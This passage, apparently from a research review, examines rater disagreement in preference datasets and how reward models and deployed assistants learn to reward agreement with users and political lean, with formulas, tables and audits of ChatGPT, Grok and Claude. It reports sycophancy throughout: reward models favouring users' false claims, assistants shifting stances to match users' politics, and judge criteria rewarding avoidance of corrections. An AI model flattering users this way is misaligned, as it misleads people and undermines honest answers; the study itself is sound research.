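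Demographics are a poor substitute for raters' positions. In PluriHarms, raters' traits explained 2.3 per cent of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9 per cent with interactions between traits included. Features of the prompts explained 27.3 per cent. Li and colleagues point out that, by design, most of the variation is between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) re-analysed several datasets of harmful language in *Who and What?*. In the two they analysed in full, one on hate speech and one on offensiveness, no rater trait had a clear effect by itself, but some traits affected how raters responded to particular wording. In the offensiveness data, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. This looks like a difference in how people read the same text, though Maurer and colleagues found that such patterns varied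 a good deal between datasets.

Political party would surely predict views on gun control better than age predicts offence. But most PARETO raters took a mix of liberal and conservative positions, so party would still wrongly predict many raters' views on a particular issue. Asking raters directly about the issue takes little effort and avoids this problem.

### Why raters disagree about ordinary answers

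Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the individual judgments behind two datasets whose creators had released only pooled labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each answer in about 12,000 pairs, so the researchers inferred preferences from the gap between ratings. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. Annotators were divided on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

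The researchers read 100 pairs that had divided raters from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check whether they could apply the list consistently, and their agreement was moderate. The table gives the most common causes, and a pair can have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
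| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one valid interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

An answer's position on a political issue isn't among the ten causes. This reflects the prompts, which are mostly everyday requests from real users, more than how people judge contested issues. It suggests that a general-purpose dataset contains few comparisons that could show how raters score stance. Raters comparing the mild and firm answers to the handgun question would presumably still disagree about length and format, so they could split for reasons unrelated to gun control.

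Pooled preferences can also hide differences between individual raters, including differences over length. Raters as a group tend to favour longer answers, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. This disagreement is consistent with each rater having an ideal length rather than always preferring longer answers.

### How reward models score divided pairs

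Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained several reward models and found that they mostly didn't give two answers similar rewards when annotators disagreed about which was better. One model learned to predict pooled ratings in HelpSteer2. On new pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average. When most annotators called the pair a tie, the average gap was 0.86. When annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, it was 1.34, closer to the gap for an agreed winner than to the gap for a tie.

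The researchers also tested whether a small gap between the rewards for two answers could identify pairs that divided annotators. On their measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect identification 1. A Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels scored 0.46. Training on every annotator's label made the model less decisive in general, but it still scored only 0.44. Two larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40. Models that predict a spread of rewards for each answer did somewhat better.

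In theory, a Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote reproduces each answer's average win rate, but a real model has to generalise from other prompts. If longer answers usually win, the model may confidently favour the longer answer even in a pair where raters were split over length. *Diverging Preferences* doesn't test this explanation. If it is right, a reward model could also learn most raters' preference for balance or firmness on one political issue and apply it to another issue where raters disagree.

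AI judges also obscure disagreement among annotators. With one popular judging prompt, the model picked a winner in 73.8 per cent of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and 73.1 per cent of those where they agreed. A developer who replaced raters with such a judge would see almost no sign of the disagreement.

### Raters who contradict themselves

So far, the disagreement has been between people. Ghafouri and colleagues look at disagreement within one person, and argue that a score often doesn't reflect a genuine preference. They distinguish four kinds of response:

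- a non-attitude, where the rater has no view but answers anyway
- a constructed preference, which the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out
- a measurement artifact, where the rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer
- a genuine preference

Non-attitudes and constructed preferences both fall under "no stable view" in the licensing example. Genuine preferences can differ in ideal points or in scoring rules, and these categories don't separate those two kinds of difference.

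To look for contradictions in PRISM, the researchers paired very similar items that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as conflicting if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One table in the paper shows that the median rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4 per cent of these pairs, but also that only 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent) conflicted.

Even the lower figure overstates how often people contradicted themselves, because in 70 of the 136 conflicting pairs the prompts were identical but the answers were different. Someone who scores one answer 80 and another 50 has expressed a preference between them, as PRISM asked raters to do.

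The 56.4 per cent figure may have the same problem on a larger scale. An appendix reports a 54.9 per cent conflict rate for a larger pool of 43,933 similar pairs. Each of PRISM's opening prompts got up to four answers, so these prompts alone could supply about 48,000 pairs of different answers to the same prompt. Such pairs therefore probably make up most of the larger pool, and the median may come from the same kind of data. The paper doesn't say so, but 56.4 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often raters contradict themselves.

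The best evidence of rater inconsistency in PRISM is 44 pairs of scores that differ by at least 15 points, even though the same person was scoring the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

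Only four of the 44 involved prompts about values. In one, a rater asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, and the model replied that it had no strong opinion and that judging someone's character takes care. The rater scored this neutral answer 87 the first time and 54 the second. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that it first seemed suitably balanced and later seemed evasive. The rater may have scored by proximity both times but changed the ideal point from what an assistant ought to say to their own opinion of West.

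Some inconsistency in PRISM's scores may come from the context in which raters saw each answer. Raters scored several answers to a prompt together, and later answers followed a conversation. The same reply could deserve a different score after a different exchange, or look better beside worse alternatives.

The researchers also acknowledge that they used judgment in classifying the cases. They assumed that nobody could plausibly have a preference about greetings, so they classed all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They didn't study the people who scored consistently, so the 25 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are.

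PluriHarms allows a different test because some of its prompts ask for the same thing in different words. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a near-equivalent request. Across three such pairs, the gap between a rater's two scores was over 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases and 15 points or less in 70.8 per cent. For the reactor prompts, 24.2 per cent of gaps were over 30 points, compared with 5 per cent for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and three pairs are a narrow basis for general claims about wording.

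### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Developers might respond by dropping the least consistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues tested how this would affect harm labels in PluriHarms. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and called raters inconsistent if their scores varied a lot within a theme compared with a random set of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, so removing the other half would raise the average harm score.

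The paper's main result is that filtering changed the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote, counting a score above 50 as harmful. Using only the more consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11 per cent), and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11 (7 per cent). The 18.6 per cent figure appears to add the two together, so 11 per cent is the better estimate of filtering's effect.

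The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and alarming prompts, so a person who scores two privacy prompts very differently may be responding to a real difference in severity.

On a contested issue, this kind of filter could remove the raters with the strongest views. Under directional scoring, a rater at +3 scores answers at −1, 0 and +1 as −6, 0 and 6, while a rater at +1 scores them as −2, 0 and 2. The first rater's scores have nine times the variance. Unless that rater feels as strongly about other subjects, the filter will treat their commitment to licensing as inconsistency. Having raters score the same item again would be a fairer test of consistency.

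Raters may choose differently when shown the same pair of answers again, even if their views are stable. A proximity rater, who prefers the answer closest to their own position, is equally far from the mild and firm answers if that position is +2, so they might well choose a different one each time. Developers should therefore repeat pairs in which the rater ought to have a clear favourite.

Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept the objection that better statistical models could handle all this as noise. If someone chooses an answer in 75 per cent of contexts, they have a weak preference, and training on it can make sense. As the earlier calculations showed, such errors can even help comparisons reflect how strongly people feel. But a noise model may not distinguish a weak preference from a random answer, or from a reaction to wording, which the reward model shouldn't learn.

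The researchers also respond to the objection that careless raters cause most of the inconsistency. They report that it persists among people who pass attention checks, and that demographic and psychological traits barely predict it. They agree that it remains an open question whether the problem is common or large enough to affect trained models, and they haven't tested whether filtering the data improves a reward model.

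The researchers also expect developers to object to the cost, and propose starting small. Repeating 5 per cent of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would add $250 and be enough to find raters who answer at random. They answer the suggestion that human feedback may matter less in future by arguing that it still shapes safety training and evaluation.

### Choice blindness

People can also fail to notice when someone else changes their answer. In the original choice-blindness experiments, researchers asked participants which of two faces they preferred, then secretly switched the chosen face for the other. Most participants didn't notice, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

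In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated this with AI answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. For four of the 20 pairs, the next page showed them the answer they had rejected, told them "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to explain their choice. They did not object to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

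The written explanations are more informative than the 91 per cent figure. In 21 per cent of swaps, people defended the answer Wu substituted. In 34.5 per cent, they described features of the answer they had originally chosen, so they evidently remembered something about it. In another 35.5 per cent, they wrote something too vague to match with either answer, such as "Good response. I like it".

Wu shows that a rater's explanation can be a poor check on their choice, which matters for datasets like Community Alignment that collect explanations. The experiment doesn't show that these people would have chosen differently if asked again, and real annotation systems record the original click without swapping it. People may also be more likely to notice a swap on contested issues. Wu cites earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes in which participants noticed between a third and a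 half of the changes, although many still defended positions they had never taken.

Wu then measured the effect of unreliable labels on reward models. In a set of 160,800 comparisons, he reversed the labels on a random 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of pairs, and trained two small models on each version. Reversing about 16 per cent of the labels halved the average reward gap in the smaller model, and reversing about 33 per cent halved it in the larger one. Yet with 10 per cent reversed, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the winner fell by less than one percentage point.

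The Bradley-Terry formula shows why the gap shrinks much faster than accuracy. If 95 per cent of raters prefer one answer, the fitted gap is 2.94. Reversing 16.3 per cent of the labels lowers the recorded share to 80 per cent and the gap to 1.41, but the same answer still scores higher. Random noise therefore has much the same effect as reducing optimisation pressure, because the push is still towards the stance most raters prefer, only weaker.

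Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the close calls, nearly wiped out the signal, while reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left most of it intact. On a contested issue with a divided pool of raters, many comparisons would be close calls. However, reversing every label in a group is much harsher than having some raters guess.

When half of all labels were wrong, the data carried no information about preferences, and the smaller model's scores tended to rise with an answer's length. On the handgun question, if raters have no stable view of how firm an answer should be, a reward model may likewise rank the longest answer first. The longest answer is often the balanced one, so noise in the ratings could be mistaken for a preference for balance.

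## What existing reward models and assistants show about stance

A reward model trained on ratings like these could learn to reward agreement with the raters, which tilts the assistant towards one side, or agreement with whoever wrote the prompt, which makes it follow each user. If hunters who oppose licensing and campaigners who support it are equally common, an assistant that agrees with every user has an average stance of zero and will appear neutral in a test that looks only at averages. Researchers need to compare answers to the same question from users with different views to detect this sycophancy, and to use questions that reveal nothing about the user to detect a lean towards one side.

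### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues define agreement with the user as A = 1 if an answer endorses the view in the prompt and A = 0 if it doesn't. They call agreement sycophantic only when the user's belief is false, but their main theorem covers any bounded property of an answer, so it also applies to agreement on contested issues, such as agreeing with a hunter about licensing.

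Training reweights the base policy by e^(β × reward). The share of agreeing answers then changes by exactly

Cov(A, e^(β × reward)) / Z

where the covariance is over the base policy's answers and Z is the average of e^(β × reward). So agreement increases when agreeing answers have a higher average e^(β × reward) than the others. Under light pressure, this is the same as having a higher average reward. Under heavy pressure, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can decide the outcome.

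In an invented example, the base policy agrees with the user 20 per cent of the time. Answers that don't agree all get a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers get 0, and the tenth, which is unusually charming, gets 4. The agreeing answers average 0.4, so a developer who checked the averages would expect training to reduce agreement.

| β | Share of answers that agree with the user |
|---|---|
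| 0 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 19% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 91% |

The effect also depends on how often the base policy already agrees. If it agreed 1 per cent of the time, training at β = 1 would raise that to only 2.3 per cent. Best-of-N selection works similarly, except that an answer's weight depends on its rank. The weight is U^(N−1), where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher.

### From raters' choices to a reward for agreement

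To relate reward to raters' preferences, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which only one answer agrees with the user. For each pair, they compute the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that preference. They average these log-odds over mixed pairs drawn from the base policy and call the result the mixed-pair bias statistic. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, this statistic equals the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average reward for the others.

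This statistic can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat the alternatives 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 54 per cent of comparisons, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or −0.09. Very light training would therefore reduce agreement, but more training would increase it. By β = 1, an assistant that started out agreeing 20 per cent of the time agrees 25 per cent of the time, because training has nearly eliminated the fawning answers and kept the mildly popular ones.

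On contested issues, raters' choices won't fit the formula exactly because raters hold different views. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap is still positive if the bias statistic is large enough to outweigh the error in the fit. If all the actual and fitted probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent and the fit is off by 5 percentage points on average, the statistic must exceed 0.05/(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.56, to meet this condition. That is equivalent to raters preferring agreement about 64 per cent of the time in every mixed pair.

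An assistant that doesn't agree with a user's factual error will correct it, but on a contested issue such as licensing it could either give a balanced answer or argue for the other side. PARETO's raters disliked arguments for the other side far more than balanced answers. A base policy that writes mostly balanced answers would therefore probably produce a much smaller bias towards agreement than one that often argues against the user.

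### Raters who write their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might reward agreement with the user. Raters may like answers that sound supportive, even if they don't share the user's view, or they may prefer answers that match their own view, which sometimes happens to be the user's. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when raters judge answers to their own prompts, because the rater is then also the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that this arrangement, which they call author-coupled labelling, produces more sycophantic reward models than having other people do the rating.

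Separating the two roles could replace sycophancy with a lean toward one side of a contested issue. Suppose 60 per cent of the pool supports licensing, everyone's prompts reveal their view, and each rater picks the answer that agrees with their own view 73 per cent of the time.

| Who rates the answers | Agreeing answer wins when the user supports licensing | Agreeing answer wins when the user opposes licensing |
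|---|---|---|
| The user | 73% | 73% |
| Someone else from the pool | 55% | 45% |

With independent raters, the reward model learns to favour licensing slightly, whoever is asking. If raters also like supportive answers for their own sake, some sycophancy would remain. A direct test would have the people who wrote a set of prompts and other people judge the same pairs of answers.

### How much preference data rewards agreement

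The best-known evidence that raters reward agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then used the features to predict which answer raters had preferred. The predictions were right 71.3 per cent of the time on new pairs, about as good as a large preference model trained on the same data. (A preference model is another name for a reward model.)

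Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points when the other features were held equal. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, and Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to account for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claims were valid, then place every answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. They applied this method to Anthropic's data, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The margin in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it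 was less agreeable.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin | Margin on contested moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +19.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +3.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate. When they counted only inappropriate agreement, the margins fell to 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points. But the margins on contested moral claims are larger than the overall margins in all three datasets, and nobody can say that agreement was the correct answer to those claims.

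The differences between datasets fit the author-coupling conjecture. Anthropic's raters and Chatbot Arena's voters judged replies to their own messages, while ten or more people judged answers to many of Community Alignment's prompts. With ties left out, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 59 per cent of comparisons in each of the first two datasets and 52 per cent in Community Alignment, so the higher number of ties in Community Alignment doesn't explain its small margin. But the datasets also differ in their instructions, countries and topics, so this is weak support for the conjecture. Three AI graders also agreed only modestly about which answer in a pair was more agreeable, though all three found positive margins in every dataset.

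### Reward models and mistaken users

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. In others, the user challenged the assistant's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average reward.

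The researchers then used best-of-N selection to test whether these reward gaps predicted behaviour. As N increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had the higher reward and less sycophantic on the others. The gaps predicted this even though the researchers had measured them on answers from a different model. The assistant was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

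These results may not carry over to contested issues. A reward model can score an answer lower for endorsing a factual mistake, but agreeing with a hunter about licensing involves no such mistake. The model might therefore score the agreeing answer higher on more than 40 per cent of prompts, or on fewer if it has learned to favour balance.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five reward models. They kept only questions that a model got right when the user made no suggestion, so that ignorance couldn't explain the errors.

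| Reward model | Favoured a user's wrong suggestion | Favoured a user's right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

The AllenAI model and one of the Skywork models both start from Llama 3.1 8B, yet one favoured wrong suggestions nearly twice as often as the other. Much of the difference must come from how their developers trained them as reward models.

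Whether a correction includes an explanation also affects its score. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and scored the answers with the preference model behind Claude 2. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers who compared these two kinds of answer mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They hadn't written the prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how raters judge replies to their own mistakes.

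Optimising against that preference model had mixed effects. For example, Sharma and colleagues found that repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but less common when they applied best-of-N selection to an earlier Claude model. The covariance condition explains how one reward model could have both effects, since the result also depends on the base policy's answers.

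### Political lean in reward models

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour one political side regardless of the user, which the tests described so far do not show. They used 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5, each pairing a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one on the same topic, similar in style and length. All three public reward models they tested scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The lean was strongly left on climate change, left on gun control and slightly right on taxation.

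Fulay and colleagues produced a similar lean without using human preferences, so the raters' own politics may not be the cause. They trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, after removing the few training examples with political content. In 11 of 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the average reward was still higher for left-leaning statements. Simple word patterns explained little of this except in one dataset, and the researchers couldn't identify the cause. One possible cause is the language model that a developer starts from, as the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests.

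A reward model can give higher scores to something raters slightly dislike. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), superficial features such as wordiness had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. So a reward model's lean is not good evidence that its raters lean the same way.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), a later test of reward models' politics, reached a different result. Elle had seven public reward models score every answer option to 493 American survey questions. She converted the scores into percentages, as if each model were a population answering the survey, and compared these with the answers of 60 social groups. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and matched groups with more extreme ideologies relatively badly.

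This doesn't necessarily contradict Fulay and colleagues. A reward model that scored all the options almost equally would look like a population whose opinions are spread evenly. It would match groups whose members disagree, but not groups whose members mostly pick the same option, whichever side they were on.

### A line or a peak

If raters' scoring rules carry over to reward models, directional scoring should produce a reward that keeps rising as answers get firmer, and proximity scoring should produce one that rises to a peak and then falls. None of these studies reports how reward changes across several strengths of stance. Fulay and colleagues used one statement on each side, which is too few to distinguish a steady rise from a peak. Elle's study comes closest, because the survey options run in order and each one gets a reward, but it reports how well the rewards match groups' opinions,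 not how they change from one option to the next. Someone could reanalyse its scores for questions whose options run from one side to the other.

A new test of reward models would be simpler than the rater study proposed earlier because it needs no raters. A researcher could write answers about licensing with stances ranging from −3 to +3, score them with several public reward models and plot the scores.

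A reward model might also reward firm answers for sounding certain, so a straight line on that plot wouldn't prove that the raters were directional. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with an expression of doubt. Hedging a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. Firm cases for and against licensing usually sound surer than mild ones, so a reward for certainty would raise both ends of the curve.

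This appears as a bonus on c² in the general formula. If the bonus is as large as the penalty from proximity scoring, the reward is a straight line even though every rater scored by proximity. The test would therefore need to include mild answers that sound certain and firm answers that sound tentative.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment that varied how strongly a chatbot agreed with the user, but not how strong a stance it took. In the experiment, 1,500 people made decisions, such as how to invest money or whether to support a public policy. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The standard version was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. For a version told to be more sycophantic, the gap was 59 points.

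Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, even though they were judging replies to their own questions, where the author-coupling conjecture predicts the strongest reward for agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of sycophancy users like best. If so, people like agreement only up to a point, but the experiment compared only two versions and can't show where that point is. The extra flattery may also have left less room for useful information.

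### Assistants that adapt to a user's politics

Audits of deployed assistants show the combined result of training and product design. In Timoneda's experiment, scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. All six systems went along with users' opinions about pineapple on pizza, so those that held back on abortion were able to adapt to users. Claude took a position on abortion with strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost never with anyone else, though it didn't adopt the conservatives' view. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held the same position with every user.

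Grok also adapted its answers on gun control to the politics it had inferred from the conversation, even though the user hadn't mentioned the topic before. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

*AI Pandering* (2026) reports an audit of ChatGPT and Grok in which AI-generated personas discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The assistants moved towards the persona's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations, and adapted most to personas with extreme views.

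Directional scoring and a proximity reward would both produce that last result. An example can use the neutral base policy from the earlier calculations, with a variance of 0.25 and β set at 4. The reward depends on how well an answer's stance suits the user's view, under either the directional or the proximity rule.

| User's view | Assistant's average stance, directional reward | Assistant's average stance, proximity reward |
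|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.33 |
| +1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |

Under both rules, the assistant moves further for the user with the stronger view, but it goes past the user's position under the directional reward and stops short of it under the proximity reward. An audit could check for overshooting by having independent readers place the user's messages and the assistant's answers on the same scale.

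Overshooting could have another cause. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) asked several older models where the two main American parties stood on survey scales. The models often exaggerated the parties' positions, and did so more than human respondents did. An assistant that has learned to match its users might overshoot a moderate Republican because it overestimates how conservative Republicans are.

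### Why audits can't trace behaviour to raters

System prompts, filters and stored information about the user can all change an assistant's answers without any change to the underlying model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user placed directly before the user's message. The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. An audit that compared two products could therefore mistake a difference in stored profiles for a difference in training. The models may have learned to respond to profiles this way from human ratings, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

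AI judges may be another source of sycophancy. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with rewards that came only from an AI judge. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness, and had another AI model write the judge's criteria. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training, models rewarded for these values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 36.9 per cent for models rewarded for the opposite values.

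The cause of balanced behaviour is just as hard to identify. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned Llama model gave balanced answers to all 84 political prompts, and that fine-tuning had moved its partisan scores towards the centre, though not to zero. A proximity reward would also move a model towards a point inside the range, but so would fine-tuning on examples of balanced answers.

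To trace an assistant's behaviour to its raters, a researcher would need the assistant from before and after reinforcement learning, the reward model and the ratings used to train it. Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, had much of this for Claude 2. They found that the model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had contributed. They couldn't isolate the human raters' effect on later changes in its behaviour, because the preference model had learned from both human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. Isolating that effect would have required a second preference model trained only on the human judgments.

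## Training methods that build in distance, disagreement or balance

A standard reward model gives each answer one number, which can't record who liked the answer or how far apart the raters were. Researchers have tried to address this by giving each rater a position of their own, by keeping the whole spread of scores, or by fixing the ideal stance without asking raters. Most of them designed their methods for other disagreements, such as how long a summary should be, so how the methods would treat a mild or firm case for licensing mostly has to be worked out from the formulas.

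### An ideal point for each rater

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, start from Coombs's ideal-point model. One version of their reward model, Model A, scores an answer x for rater i as

score = −‖f(x) − f(aᵢ)‖²

where f is a neural network that turns an answer and its prompt into a point in a space, and aᵢ is the rater's ideal point. The wider the gap between the two answers' scores, the more likely the rater is to choose the closer one. If the space has one dimension and f leaves stances as they are, this is the proximity rule.

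A rater's choices narrow down their position. Someone who picks the mild answer (+1) over the balanced one (0) must be above +0.5, and if they also pick it over the firm one (+3), they must be below +2. Few raters make enough comparisons to locate their ideal point in a space with many dimensions, so PAL restricts each ideal point to a weighted average of a small number of prototype points, which it learns and all raters share.

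Training starts with random prototypes and weights. For each batch of comparisons, the algorithm calculates the raters' ideal points and their distances from the two answers in each comparison. It then adjusts the network, the prototypes and the weights so that the chosen answer is closer than the rejected one. For a new rater, the developer fits only the weights, using a few of the rater's comparisons, and keeps everything else fixed.

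If the raters are in fact directional, a rater at +1 picks the firm answer over the mild one. A one-dimensional PAL would therefore place this rater above +2, treating a lukewarm supporter as a committed one. If the learned position were +3, PAL would correctly predict the rater's choice between any two answers up to +3. But it would score an answer at +5 below the firm answer, although this rater prefers the one at +5.

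With more dimensions, PAL can reproduce directional scoring exactly. If the network maps a stance c to the point (c, √(9 − c²)), which lies on a circle, and the rater's ideal point is (1, 0), the squared distances are 10 for the balanced answer, 8 for the mild one and 4 for the firm one. The squared distance falls by twice the increase in c, just as the directional product 2vc rises by twice that increase for a rater at +1. So a good fit from a model like this wouldn't show that raters score stances by proximity, because the distance is measured in a space that the network has learned. To find out which rule the model was using, a developer would have to plot the scores against independently measured stances.

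Chen and colleagues' Model B replaces distance with a dot product, which multiplies two vectors together. It first scales both vectors to the same length, so only the angle between them matters. In one dimension, scaling would turn the mild and firm answers into the same point, leaving only the side they take, as in Matthews's directional model. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes an implementation of PAL that takes the dot product of the answer's vector and the rater's "ideal point". If the vectors aren't scaled first, this is Rabinowitz and Macdonald's formula in many dimensions, although the term "ideal point" suggests a proximity model. A developer who wants a proximity model would need to check that the code uses distance.

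PAL works well on data with artificial disagreement. When Chen and colleagues added colour filters to pairs of images and simulated users who preferred different filters, PAL predicted 95.2 per cent of choices, against 75.4 per cent for a single reward model. On real comparisons of Reddit summaries, extra prototypes made almost no difference. Accuracy was 59.3 per cent with one prototype, 59.7 with five and 59.5 with ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to strict instructions and the screening of annotators, which remove disagreement from the data. They didn't test PAL on answers that take political stances of different strengths.

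### Keeping the spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda result, also propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each answer. In the simpler version, the distribution is a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that answer A beats answer B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version gives a probability to each of a set of evenly spaced scores, so it can have two peaks where raters form two camps.

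Neither version assumes a scoring rule, but the developer's use of the spread matters more under one rule than the other. Suppose 60 per cent of raters are at +1 and 40 per cent at −1, and the model has recovered their scores perfectly.

| Answer | Directional: average | Directional: lowest | Proximity: average | Proximity: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Mild (+1) | 0.4 | −2 | −1.6 | −4 |
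| Firm (+3) | 1.2 | −6 | −8.8 | −16 |

A developer who maximises the average score gets the balanced answer from proximity raters but the firm one from directional raters, who push the assistant to an extreme. A developer who is cautious about disagreement, and so maximises a score near the bottom of each distribution of scores, gets the balanced answer from both groups.

Siththaranjan and colleagues did use the distribution cautiously, but to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. They trained reward models on a mixture of comparisons, some judged for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, without labelling which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 per cent of the jailbreaks tested. The version with separate probabilities did so for 32 per cent when they used its average, and 13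 per cent when they used the score at the bottom 1 per cent of the distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

They also propose a measure of how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves rather than from factors hidden from the model. In the normal-curve version, this was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the mixture. A developer who saw a low figure on political prompts could tell that raters disagree, but not why.

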